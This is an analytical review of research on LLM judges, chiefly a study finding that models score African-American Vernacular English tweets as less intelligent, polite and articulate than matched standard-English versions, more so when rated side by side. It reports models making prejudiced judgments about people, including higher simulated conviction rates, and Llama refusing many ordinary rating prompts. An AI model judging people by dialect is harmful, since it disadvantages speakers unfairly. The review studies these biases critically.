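Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same contrast in a wider range of tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options, or said how strongly they preferred one, than when they matched options or priced them. Ratings fell in between. A plausible reason is that people can decide which option is better by looking at what matters most, but have to work out a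 trade-off to give an amount.

If judge models behave as people do, forced choice will produce stronger preferences than side-by-side scoring when one item is better on the attribute the judge treats as most important.

The prominence effect does not explain the reversal with the CD players. As Hsee points out, telling students the range of distortion made the figures easier to interpret but gave them no reason to care more about sound quality.

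### Judging job candidates together

In Hsee and Zhang's experiments, comparison drew attention to differences that mattered little. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2016) found that comparison can also draw attention away from an irrelevant feature. In the experiment, students played employers who hired someone for a task and earned $1 for each correct answer that person gave. The task was either adding two-digit numbers, which people stereotypically associate with men, or finding words in a grid of letters, which they associate with women.

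The candidates had already completed two rounds. Employers saw a candidate's gender and first-round score, knew that the average score was 10, and earned money based on how the person they hired had done in the second round. They could hire a candidate they had seen or take someone at random from the pool. In the separate condition, they saw one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10. In the joint condition, they saw a man and a woman, one of whom had scored 9 and the other 10. First-round scores predicted second-round scores but gender did not, so employers who wanted to earn more had good reason to consider the score and ignore gender.

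In the working-paper version of the study, 65% of employers who saw only a man with a score of 9 in the arithmetic task hired him, while 44% of those who saw only a woman with a score of 10 hired her. When employers saw these two candidates together, 3% hired the man, 57% hired the woman, and the rest took a random person. With three options instead of two, each candidate should be chosen less often in the joint condition, but the woman's share still rose. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers hired the weaker candidate in the separate condition and 8% did in the joint one. The change was smaller in the word task, where employers paid attention to scores in both conditions.

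Evaluability offers one explanation. An employer who believes that men are better at arithmetic can apply that belief to a man considered alone, just as a buyer can judge a torn cover without seeing another dictionary. A score of 9 is harder to interpret when the average is 10, since one point might be trivial. If the employer also sees a candidate who scored 10, they can at least tell which score is lower.

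Bohnet and colleagues cite Hsee's hypothesis, but they emphasize two other mechanisms. Comparison may make people reason more carefully instead of relying on intuition, and a second candidate provides more evidence about whether the stereotype is true. All three explanations predict the same result here, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

A further test makes it unlikely that employers disliked hiring women for arithmetic or men for word puzzles. Employers saw one candidate's second-round score, on which the employers' pay directly depended. They hired 35% of the men and 41% of the women for arithmetic, and almost equal shares of men and women for the word task. The bias in the main experiment therefore seems to have come from beliefs about how well candidates would perform.

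The joint condition never included a man and a woman with the same score, so we don't know whether comparison reduces the effect of gender when two candidates have equal scores. Gender might even have decided the choice in that case.

### When comparison should help and when it should harm

These experiments support the prediction that comparison improves a judgment when it makes a relevant attribute easier to assess, and worsens it when the attribute is irrelevant. Many comparisons will make both kinds of attribute easier to assess.

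Suppose two answers about a shop's return policy are judged for accuracy, and one gives a deadline of 30 days and the other 14. A judge that reads only one answer may have no reason to doubt its deadline, but a judge that reads both can see that at least one is wrong and check the question more carefully. It can also see that one answer is twice as long. Length has no bearing on accuracy, but comparison makes it easier to assess, as it does the number of entries in a dictionary. Whether the verdict improves depends on how much weight the judge gives to the conflicting deadlines and to the difference in length.

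Some researchers test models for bias by making them choose between equally qualified candidates. Bohnet and colleagues did not study this case, in which comparing the candidates reveals no relevant difference. The prediction also assumes that people judge each attribute independently, but people who compare two groups often rate the warmer one as less competent.

### Why models may differ from people

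All these experiments were on people, and the results may not carry over to models. Hsee and colleagues stress that how hard an attribute is to evaluate depends on what the evaluator knows. A student may have no idea what a distortion of 0.01% means, while a language model may have learned the usual range from product reviews. Such a model could judge the CD players well one at a time and gain little from comparison. But a model that can state the usual range when asked doesn't necessarily use it when giving a rating.

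Models can also judge items in stricter isolation than people. Someone who rates 50 essays in a row remembers the earlier ones, so Hsee and colleagues regard this as partly joint evaluation. A model that receives each essay in a new prompt cannot remember the others, so its separate ratings could miss more than those of an experienced human marker, unless its training has given it a stable standard.

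The proposed mechanisms may not apply to models either. Comparison might lead people to reason more carefully, but a developer can have a model reason at length about one item or answer immediately about two. And a model that predicts how happy someone will be with a piece of chocolate can't later eat it to check the prediction, so researchers have to compare the prediction with people's reports.

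Repeating the original experiments on a model is an unreliable test, because the model may have read about the dictionaries and may reproduce the published result. New items avoid that problem. Researchers can borrow from the experiment with the CD players and add the typical range of an attribute to an absolute prompt. If the separate scores then move towards the side-by-side scores, the judge probably lacked a standard of comparison, and the extra information may make the second item unnecessary.

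## An experiment on dialect: the same tweets rated alone and side by side

If comparison draws attention to irrelevant differences, the effect should be easy to see when two texts mean the same thing and differ only in wording. Kondapally and colleagues tested this with tweets in standard American English and another variety. They had three language models rate each tweet on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, once alone and once next to a version of the same tweet in the other variety. The models favoured the standard version in both cases, usually more strongly when they saw the two together.

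African-American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Millions of people in mostly Black communities in the United States and Canada speak it. It differs systematically from Standard American English (SAE). For example, "she be drinking" means that she usually drinks, and a speaker can say "she parking" where SAE requires "she's parking". People who don't know these rules often think such forms are mistakes.

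### The tweets

Groenwold, Ou and colleagues created the pairs to test GPT-2, an early language model, in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020). The AAVE tweets come from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), which used location and census data to estimate how closely a tweet's language matches that of African-American neighbourhoods. This method identifies AAVE only indirectly, since not all African Americans speak it and some other people do.

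Groenwold and colleagues kept tweets that had at least 15 words and an estimated probability of at least 99.9%. They removed hashtags and emoji, then paid crowd workers in the United States to rewrite each tweet in SAE while keeping its structure and intent. This produced 2,019 pairs, averaging about 21 words in AAVE and 22 in SAE.

One of the AAVE tweets begins "He up stairs right now and I'm down here getting ready" and ends "nite nite". The SAE version begins "He is upstairs", ends "Night night", and adds full stops and an apostrophe. The two versions differ in spelling and punctuation as well as grammar, which makes it harder to tell which difference a judge is responding to.

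Most of the pairs seem to mean the same thing. When Groenwold and colleagues had other people check 156 of them, native AAVE speakers judged that 90% had the same intent, and people who switch between the two varieties put it at 95%. But the crowd workers were told to replace the n-word and keep swear words that are not specific to AAVE, so in pairs where the n-word occurs, a judge could score the AAVE version as ruder because of that one word.

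### The matched-guise method

The psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the matched-guise method in 1960. In its classic form, listeners hear one bilingual person read the same passage in two languages, believe they are hearing two people, and rate the character of each. The voice and the content are the same, so a difference in the ratings shows an attitude towards the language or its speakers. Later studies applied the method to accents and dialects, including AAVE.

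Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method to language models. They put a tweet into an unfinished sentence such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be' and measured the probability that the model would continue with a given adjective, then did the same with the tweet's counterpart in the other dialect. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference in the probabilities had to come from the text.

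Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models. The five adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to AAVE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt described people as Black and contained no tweet, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". They call associations with the dialect covert and associations with the stated race overt.

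The same prejudice affected the models' decisions. The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes imaginary trials in which a statement by the defendant was the only evidence. The models convicted in 69% of cases when the statement was in AAVE and 62% when it was in SAE.

As a control in the preprint, Hofmann and colleagues also inserted random errors into the SAE tweets and measured how strongly the result evoked old stereotypes of African Americans. The noisy tweets scored 0.048 and the AAVE tweets 0.097, although the noisy ones were much harder for the models to process. A general bias against untidy text could therefore explain part of the effect but not all of it. They ran this control only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, all now very old.

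All of these experiments gave the model one text at a time. Kondapally and colleagues used the same 2,019 pairs but added side-by-side scoring, so their study can show whether the prejudice depends on the format.

### The prompts

Their prompts asked for scores on 12 traits from 1 (the content does not show the trait) to 5 (it shows it strongly and completely). The traits form six opposing pairs:

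- intelligence and stupidity
- determination and laziness
- calmness and aggression
- politeness and rudeness
- sophistication and unsophistication
- articulation and incoherence

Kondapally and colleagues chose them largely from a series of racial stereotype studies that began in 1933 and from research on attitudes to AAVE. Under absolute prompting, the model saw one tweet and returned 12 scores. In side-by-side scoring, it saw both tweets and returned 24 scores, starting with all 12 for the first tweet. Each format had one version that named each tweet's dialect and one that did not.

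The models were Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta; DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek; and a small OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. All three date from 2024, and the companies have since released much stronger models.

The researchers sent each prompt five times and kept the most common score for each trait. This removes some random variation, but the scores often changed between runs. DeepSeek-V3 gave the same score in all five runs for 37% to 71% of prompts, depending on the trait and dialect, compared with 17% to 39% for GPT-4.0-mini and 5% to 27% for Llama. All three were less consistent on AAVE tweets than on SAE tweets.

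### Three measures of the difference

Kondapally and colleagues report the paired Cohen's d, which is positive when SAE tweets scored higher on average. Bias against AAVE therefore appears as a positive d for traits like politeness and a negative d for traits like rudeness.

Their second measure, the counterfactual fairness gap, is based on the idea that a judgment is fair if it stays the same when an irrelevant attribute changes. For N pairs, with a as the score of the SAE tweet and b as the score of its AAVE counterpart,

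gap = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_N − b_N|) / N

Suppose a judge scores one pair 4 and 2 for politeness, and another pair 2 and 4. The average difference is zero, so d is zero, but the gap is 2 because the scores in each pair differ by 2. The gap doesn't show which dialect the judge favours.

The third measure, the Q value, adapts the score that Hofmann and colleagues used for adjectives. For each trait and each possible score s,

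Q(s) = average of log( P(s for the AAVE tweet) / P(s for the SAE tweet) )

where P is the probability that the model gives that score. If a judge has a 30% chance of giving an AAVE tweet a 2 for intelligence and a 15% chance of giving its SAE counterpart a 2, the logarithm is 0.69. A positive Q means that the score is more likely for AAVE tweets, and a negative one means that it is more likely for SAE tweets.

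Q can show a difference between two tweets that get the same final score, much as token-weighted scores can. For Llama under absolute prompting, Q was 0.62 for a politeness score of 2, so that score was typically almost twice as likely for the AAVE version. A 2 means a tweet is barely polite, so this result fits the usual stereotypes, although Kondapally and colleagues list it among the exceptions. Stupidity was a real exception, because a score of 3 was more likely for SAE tweets (Q = −1.10).

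For DeepSeek-V3, most Q values were close to zero, even though its final scores for the two dialects differed clearly on most traits. Q therefore adds little evidence of amplification, and the other two measures matter more.

### Results for separate and side-by-side scores

Under absolute prompting with no dialect labels, all three models gave SAE tweets higher scores on positive traits and lower scores on negative ones. Every difference was statistically significant except Llama's for determination. The effects were often modest, and Llama's d was below 0.5 in size for nine of the 12 traits. The largest effects in every model were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication. Across the models, d ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 for articulation and was below 0.2 for determination.

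In side-by-side scoring, most of the differences kept their direction and grew. DeepSeek-V3 changed most, with d rising by an average of 51.78%. Its d was above 0.5 in size for 11 traits, up from eight, leaving only determination below that level. d also grew for almost all traits with Llama and for a majority with GPT-4.0-mini. The few effects that changed sign, such as the one for determination, were close to zero under absolute prompting.

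The fairness gaps also grew. GPT-4.0-mini's rose for every trait, and DeepSeek-V3 ended up with the largest gaps of the three. The main text describes the rise as consistent, but the figure caption mentions only some gaps growing, so the 36 gaps may not all have increased.

The table gives the average score for SAE tweets minus the average for AAVE tweets, in points, from the side-by-side prompts.

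| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Determination | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Calmness | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Politeness | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Sophistication | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Articulation | 0.81 | 0.64 | 1.48 |
| Stupidity | −0.69 | −0.39 | −0.85 |
| Laziness | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| Aggression | −0.34 | – | −0.51 |
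| Rudeness | −0.78 | −0.37 | −0.58 |
| Unsophistication | −1.26 | −0.66 | −1.41 |
| Incoherence | −1.21 | – | −1.40 |

The table leaves out two figures for GPT-4.0-mini because the published averages appear to contain errors. The average aggression score for SAE tweets is listed as 1.20 with a standard deviation of 1.08, but scores from 1 to 5 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.87. SAE tweets are also more incoherent than AAVE tweets in the published averages, which contradicts the paper's description of the results. The paper has smaller errors too. For example, one of the paper's tables lists Llama-3.1-8B as having 3 billion parameters instead of 8 billion.

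Averages can hide how uneven the judgments are. In the side-by-side scores that the paper prints for the tweet ending "nite nite", both versions scored the same for intelligence, determination, calmness, politeness, rudeness and stupidity. The AAVE version scored one point lower for aggression. But it got a 5 for incoherence, compared with 2 for the SAE version, and a 2 for articulation, compared with 4.

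### Did the gap grow in points?

A higher correlation between the two scores can raise a paired d without widening the gap. The fairness gap partly avoids this problem because it isn't divided by a standard deviation, and closer agreement between the two scores would make it smaller. But random variation can also raise the fairness gap, and Kondapally and colleagues interpret GPT-4.0-mini's wider gaps as a sign of greater volatility.

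The best test would compare the average scores in the two formats, but the paper prints averages only for side-by-side scoring. The fairness gaps under absolute prompting still limit how far apart the averages in that format can be, because the difference between two averages can't exceed the average absolute difference. Kondapally and colleagues call their gaps normalized, which probably means they divided them by 4, the distance from 1 to 5. Llama's gaps of 0.27 for incoherence and 0.26 for unsophistication would then equal 1.08 and 1.04 points. Its side-by-side averages differ by 1.21 and 1.26 points, so the difference grew on these two traits, though possibly not by much.

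For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini, most gaps under absolute prompting were between 0.08 and 0.17, which is at most 0.68 points. DeepSeek-V3's side-by-side averages differed by more than 0.68 points on six traits, which suggests that several of its average differences grew. GPT-4.0-mini's side-by-side averages didn't differ by that much on any trait, so the comparison doesn't show whether its average differences grew.

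DeepSeek-V3's articulation scores allow another check that doesn't depend on how the researchers normalized the gaps. Its paired d under absolute prompting was at most 0.69. Dividing the mean gap by the average of the two standard deviations instead, as Lakens recommends, can't give a result much above 1.0 unless the scores of the two versions were negatively correlated, which is unlikely for two versions of the same tweet. The same calculation for side-by-side scoring gives 1.48 / 0.755, or about 2.0. A higher correlation between the paired scores can't explain that rise. The gap in points could be the same under both methods only if the separate scores were about twice as spread out as the side-by-side scores.

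The paper also counts how often each dialect received each score. AAVE tweets got a 3 for stupidity 1,366 more times than SAE tweets under absolute prompting, and 4,458 more times in side-by-side scoring. They got a 1 for sophistication 2,576 more times under absolute prompting and 4,211 more times in side-by-side scoring. Llama answered about 1.5 times as many prompts in side-by-side scoring, which would widen these gaps somewhat. That could account for most of the increase in the sophistication gap, but not for the threefold increase in the stupidity gap.

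The amplification looks real for DeepSeek-V3, likely for some of Llama's traits, and uncertain in size for GPT-4.0-mini. For DeepSeek-V3, both d and the gap in points grew, and neither lower noise nor uniform contrast alone would cause both increases. The model may give more weight to grammar and spelling when it sees both versions, but lower noise and contrast together could also explain the increases.

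### Other differences between the two formats

The prompts differed in more than the number of tweets. The absolute prompt asks the model to analyse the "content" of a tweet and never mentions a person. The side-by-side prompt also refers to content, but it asks for the scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2". Kondapally and colleagues write that they wanted the models to evaluate the text and not the speaker. Hofmann and colleagues showed that models have strong stereotypes about people who use AAVE, so the headings may have worked against this aim. If a model scores the tweet in the absolute format and its author in the side-by-side format, the bias could grow even if comparison itself has no effect. A researcher could test this by adding the heading "Person 1" to the absolute prompt.

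The order of the tweets could also have affected the scores. The printed prompt with dialect labels puts the SAE tweet first, and if every prompt did so, a preference for the first tweet would look the same as a preference for SAE. This is a serious concern for models from 2024, because Lukassen and colleagues found strong position bias in two models from that year. A general advantage for the first tweet should raise its scores on every positive trait, so it is somewhat reassuring that DeepSeek-V3's average scores for determination differed by only 0.03 points between the dialects. Running each pair in both orders would be a much better check.

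Refusals complicate the results for Llama. Under absolute prompting it refused to rate 42% of the AAVE tweets and 39% of the SAE tweets, usually citing rules against profiling or judging individuals. In side-by-side scoring it refused only 11% of the pairs. Kondapally and colleagues excluded refusals, so the two formats cover different sets of tweets. If Llama rates the dialects differently on the tweets it refused to rate alone, part of the amplification comes from including those tweets in the side-by-side results. The researchers could rule this out by using only pairs that Llama rated in both formats. The other two models almost never refused, so their results don't have this problem.

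Kondapally and colleagues also tested two other Llama models of a similar size. Both showed bias in the same direction, but their side-by-side effects were smaller than those of Llama-3.1-8B. The strength of the effect therefore varies even between closely related models, and three main models are too few to estimate how common strong amplification is.

### Naming the dialect

Labeling each tweet with its dialect slightly reduced d for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama under absolute prompting. In side-by-side scoring, the labels increased d for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. With the labels, these two models also had a larger d in side-by-side scoring than under absolute prompting on nearly every trait, and many of the effects were large. The biggest increases were for articulation, politeness and sophistication.

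The paper's discussion describes an increase for all models and traits, while its conclusion mentions only some traits. The conclusion matches the detailed results better.

The label's effect may seem surprising, because developers train models to avoid open prejudice. Kondapally and colleagues present their result as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that overt stereotypes were much more positive than covert ones, but the two results can both be right. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and showed the tweet as well. A model could give positive answers about Black people in general and still give AAVE tweets low scores when a label points out the dialect.

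The positive overt stereotypes were also not universal. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used a similar method on models further trained on human feedback and found unfavourable associations in all of them when the prompt named African Americans.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) supports the finding about labels. The study paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Alemannic and Bavarian, with Standard German versions. Every model tested linked the dialects to negative adjectives and showed the same bias when making decisions about people. Explicitly labeling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than showing a sentence in dialect did.

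### Bias or a real difference in the writing

If two tweets have the same intent, their content should be equally polite, intelligent and lazy, so the correct difference between their scores is zero. Any consistent difference is then bias, and a larger difference in side-by-side scoring is exaggeration.

This argument is weaker for some traits than for others. The largest differences were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which depend more on how something is written than intelligence does. A judge could reasonably give a slightly lower score for articulation to a tweet that runs three sentences together without punctuation. That wouldn't justify a penalty for AAVE grammar, which is as regular as SAE grammar, but the pairs don't let us separate the effects of grammar and punctuation. A third version of each tweet, with SAE grammar but the original spelling and punctuation,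 would help. The scores for rudeness and aggression have a different problem, because the crowd workers removed the n-word from the SAE versions.

The ratings for intelligence and stupidity are better evidence, because a missing full stop is almost no indication of whether a thought is stupid. Yet when DeepSeek-V3 rated tweets side by side, it scored the AAVE tweets 0.85 points higher for stupidity.

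Kondapally and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same results: tests with separate ratings may underestimate how biased a model is. Both interpretations can hold, because side-by-side scoring exaggerates the difference between the tweets and so makes a prejudice in the model easier to detect. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has any dialect bias may therefore prefer side-by-side scoring, but someone who wants fair scores should avoid it for such traits.

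The study doesn't show how often a biased score would change a real decision. A recruiter would normally have other information about two applicants, and few job applications are written like tweets.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

The researchers tried two remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. The first was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the SAE version under absolute prompting. They chose the SAE scores because those were less negative, not because they consider SAE the correct way to write. They used 1,376 pairs for training and 173 others for testing.

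Under absolute prompting, the fine-tuned model had a smaller d for about half of the traits, including laziness, unsophistication and incoherence, and a larger d for others, including intelligence, articulation and rudeness. The results were worse in side-by-side scoring, where d shrank for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression but grew for the other eight traits.

One likely reason is that each training example contained only one tweet. The model learned which score to give a single tweet, which may not affect how it scores two tweets together. Some of the increases in d may also reflect more consistent scores after fine-tuning rather than wider gaps. Llama also refused far fewer prompts after fine-tuning (about 5% for AAVE tweets and 3% for SAE tweets), so the results before and after don't cover quite the same tweets.

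For the other remedy, Kondapally and colleagues added a reminder to the prompt that people can express the same meaning in different dialects, followed by the instruction "Do not let dialect influence your evaluation." The main text says this reduced bias in side-by-side scoring and for several traits under absolute prompting, but the appendix captions describe small, mixed changes that often failed to carry over to side-by-side scoring. The instruction may help a little, but it is no more dependable than telling a judge to ignore the order of the answers.

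Adjusting a model's internal calculations may work better. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six models continue text written in AAVE. All six preferred a continuation in standard English, such as "I'm going to stay in my room", to an equally valid one that began "Imma". Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's calculations as it processes a text, changed this preference more than prompting or fine-tuning did. But the study measured which words a model prefers to write, and steering might not have the same effect on a judge's scores.

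Dialect bias can also affect rankings when a model scores each text separately. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, and reported biases against African American Language. A reward model's scores can have many decimal places, so ties are rare. If a developer uses the scores only to decide which response is better, even a tiny penalty for dialect can decide between two otherwise equal responses.

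## Opposing traits: when a higher score on one means a lower score on the other

Kondapally and colleagues argue that side-by-side scoring would widen the gap between the two dialects because language models often treat opposing traits, such as politeness and rudeness, as closely related. A tweet that scores higher on one tends to score lower on the other. A slight preference for the SAE version of a tweet could then grow under comparison, because a small lead in politeness would also lower its rudeness score. Their data support the link between the traits, but the link alone can't widen a gap.

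To support the idea, they cite *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), which found that comparison can strengthen a judge's biases but didn't measure opposing traits. Its judges either picked the better of two answers or gave each answer one overall score, and the researchers checked the results against human preferences. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a judge comparing two answers concentrates on superficial features, such as length or an authoritative tone. That would change how much weight the judge gives each feature, which can happen whether or not it also scores an opposite trait.

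### How closely the scores move together

To check whether the models treated the traits as opposites, Kondapally and colleagues calculated Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x is a tweet's score on a positive trait and y is its score on the negative counterpart,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the average scores and Σ means adding up over all tweets. An r of −1 means that y falls in exact proportion as x rises, and an r of 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship. The table gives r for side-by-side scoring without dialect labels, first for the AAVE tweets and then for the SAE tweets.

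| Trait pair | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, rudeness | −0.83 / −0.85 | −0.83 / −0.85 | −0.87 / −0.85 |
| Sophistication, unsophistication | −0.78 / −0.74 | −0.76 / −0.81 | −0.85 / −0.85 |
| Calmness, aggression | −0.77 / −0.61 | −0.72 / −0.76 | −0.80 / −0.78 |
| Articulation, incoherence | −0.77 / −0.70 | −0.57 / −0.48 | −0.74 / −0.80 |
| Intelligence, stupidity | −0.51 / −0.27 | −0.67 / −0.71 | −0.70 / −0.69 |
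| Determination, laziness | −0.15 / −0.16 | −0.35 / −0.34 | −0.21 / −0.20 |

Politeness and rudeness have the strongest correlation in all three models, and determination and laziness have the weakest. The weak correlation makes sense because a tweet about the weather, for example, shows neither trait. Kondapally and colleagues report that the correlations were generally weaker and less uniform under absolute prompting, where determination and laziness sometimes had no correlation.

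A strong negative correlation between the scores for two traits doesn't show that a model derives one score from the other. Polite tweets are rarely rude, so a judge that scored each trait in its own prompt would also produce a negative correlation.

Stronger correlations under comparison are also ambiguous, because random error weakens a correlation. If the errors in the two scores are independent,

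observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

where reliability is the share of the variation in the scores that is not random error. With a true r of −0.9, the observed r is −0.63 if both reliabilities are 0.7, and −0.81 if both are 0.9. Less noise in side-by-side scores could therefore strengthen the correlations even if the model links the traits no more closely than before.

The correlations also don't measure the difference between the dialects, because Kondapally and colleagues calculated them separately for each one. Adding half a point to the politeness score of every SAE tweet would widen the politeness gap but leave every r in the table unchanged.

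### Why a mirror image does not widen the gap

Suppose a judge treats rudeness as the exact reverse of politeness. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rudeness score is then always 6 minus the politeness score. If the SAE tweets average 4.0 for politeness and the AAVE tweets average 3.7, their averages for rudeness are 2.0 and 2.3. Both gaps are 0.3 points. In general, if a is the politeness score of the SAE tweet and b that of the AAVE tweet,

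rudeness gap = (6 − a) − (6 − b) = −(a − b)

The gap changes sign but keeps its size, even though the two traits are as closely linked as possible. The paired Cohen's d also keeps its size, because the spread of the differences within pairs doesn't change.

Subtracting each tweet's rudeness score from its politeness score gives a combined index with a larger gap between the two dialects, 0.6 points. But the index also has twice the range, from −4 to 4, so d would be the same as for either trait alone if the traits were perfect mirror images. In practice they are not, so some of the random error in the two scores cancels out and d is somewhat larger.

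Opposing traits can also double the number of traits that show a bias. If a judge is biased on each of six positive traits and mirrors each score on the opposite trait, it will show a bias on all 12. The six extra bars make a chart of the results look more alarming, but they add no information.

Neither kind of doubling explains why side-by-side scoring gives larger gaps than absolute prompting. Kondapally and colleagues requested all 12 scores in one output in both formats, so scores for opposing traits could mirror each other even when the model saw only one tweet. Consistent with this, Llama's fairness gaps for politeness and rudeness were both 0.23 under absolute prompting.

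### Scores that are not mirror images

The scale gives a judge no reason to mirror its scores exactly. A tweet that is neither polite nor rude should get a 1 for both traits, but a judge following the 6-minus-score rule that gave it a 1 for politeness would have to give it a 5 for rudeness.

DeepSeek-V3's side-by-side averages include an exception to the rule, with a large gap between SAE and AAVE tweets on laziness but almost none on determination. For determination, the SAE tweets averaged 3.03 and the AAVE tweets 3.00. For laziness, the averages were 2.12 and 3.02, but they would have been 2.97 and 3.00 if laziness had mirrored determination.

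Individual pairs of tweets show the same thing. For the tweet ending "nite nite", the SAE version scored 2 for sophistication and the AAVE version scored 1, a difference of one point. For unsophistication, they scored 2 and 5, a difference of three points.

GPT-4.0-mini is an even odder apparent exception, but it is poor evidence against the hypothesis because its published incoherence averages are probably wrong. The SAE tweets average higher than the AAVE tweets on both articulation (3.51 and 2.87) and incoherence (2.80 and 2.22), yet a figure caption associates incoherence with AAVE in every model. If the two incoherence averages were swapped by accident, the true gap is 0.58 points in the expected direction, close to the 0.64 for articulation.

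### How one score could affect the next

Opposing traits can widen a gap only if the model's earlier scores lead it to set later scores further apart. This is possible in side-by-side scoring because the model writes all 24 scores in one output, starting with the 12 for the first tweet. Suppose it has given the first tweet a 4 for politeness and a 2 for rudeness, and the second tweet a 3 for politeness. To stay consistent, it might give the second tweet a higher rudeness score than it otherwise would.

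A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let u be the gap that each trait would have if the judge scored it alone, and λ the share of one gap that carries over to the next trait in the list. After reversing the negative traits so that all gaps have the same sign,

gap on a trait = u + λ × gap on the previous trait

If u is 0.2 and λ is 0.5, the gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4, which is twice what the gap would be without carry-over.

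However, the same process can occur under absolute prompting. A low score for intelligence can lower the scores that follow it even if the model never sees another tweet, and the gap between the two tweets' scores will grow in the same way. The hypothesis therefore holds only if λ is larger under comparison. This is plausible because the output in side-by-side scoring already contains numbers for both tweets, but the study doesn't test it.

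If scores carry over, gaps should tend to be larger for traits later in the list. The printed prompts always list the traits in the same order, so we can compare the earlier and later trait in each opposing pair. In DeepSeek-V3's side-by-side averages, the later trait has the larger gap in all six pairs, although the difference is sometimes tiny (0.57 for politeness and 0.58 for rudeness). The later trait also has the larger gap in five of Llama's six pairs, and in three of the four GPT-4.0-mini pairs that have no apparent errors.

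This pattern fits carry-over but has another possible explanation. In five of the six pairs, the later trait is the negative one, so the models may differ more on negative traits. In the sixth pair, incoherence comes before its positive counterpart, articulation. DeepSeek-V3 has a slightly larger gap on articulation, while Llama has a clearly larger gap on incoherence. Changing the order of the traits would help separate the two explanations.

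### Spillover between criteria

There is some evidence that when a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the scores affect each other. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models score stories and news summaries on four or six criteria, such as coherence and relevance. Their prompt was much like the one in the dialect study, with scores from 1 to 5 and no explanations. They changed only the order of the criteria, and in 58 of 60 tests a criterion's score depended on its place in the list. The largest difference in a criterion's average score between two positions was 0.80 points.

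These judges saw one text at a time, so the results confirm that order matters even when judges aren't comparing texts. They don't show whether a low score on one criterion lowered the score on the next. And a shift that affects two texts equally doesn't change the gap between their scores.

*Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that can process images as well as text, is closer to the question because its judges compared two responses. GPT-4o performed clearly worse when it judged all the criteria in one output instead of one at a time, even though it was prompted to treat each criterion independently. The change affected other models differently. The paper's explanation is that a judge writing several verdicts in a row becomes more likely to favour the same response on all of them.

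Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises ratings of unrelated qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this research as a reason to have judge models assess one criterion at a time. A halo effect would also lower scores on negative traits, so a strong negative correlation between politeness and rudeness may reflect a general impression of the tweet rather than a specific link between the two traits.

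Judging each criterion separately doesn't reliably make judges more accurate, though. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 12 models compared pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They assessed either all five criteria in one call or each in a separate call. On average, using separate calls made little difference to how well their verdicts agreed with human preferences. When the models also had to explain each verdict, all 12 agreed less with people when they used separate calls.

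Agreement with people is an indirect measure of spillover, because a judge can be wrong on several criteria without one error causing another. A more direct test could use the 225 pairs, about 10% of the total, in which people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. If judges split their verdicts on these pairs less often in a joint call than in separate calls, the verdict on one criterion is probably influencing the verdict on another.

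### The geometry of antonyms

Studies of how models represent words may explain such spillover. A language model represents a word as a vector, a long list of numbers that marks a position in a space with many dimensions. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, subtracted the vectors of negative words from those of their positive antonyms, such as "cruel" from "kind". They averaged the differences for ten similar pairs to get an axis, a direction in the space that runs from cruel to kind. They built 28 such axes from the vectors that three versions of Google's Gemma 3 use for individual words.

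Many of the axes point in partly the same direction. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the similarity between two axes correlated at 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on the same two scales were related. The overlap also affected the model's answers. For example, moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call winter kind. These effects were larger when the two axes were more similar.

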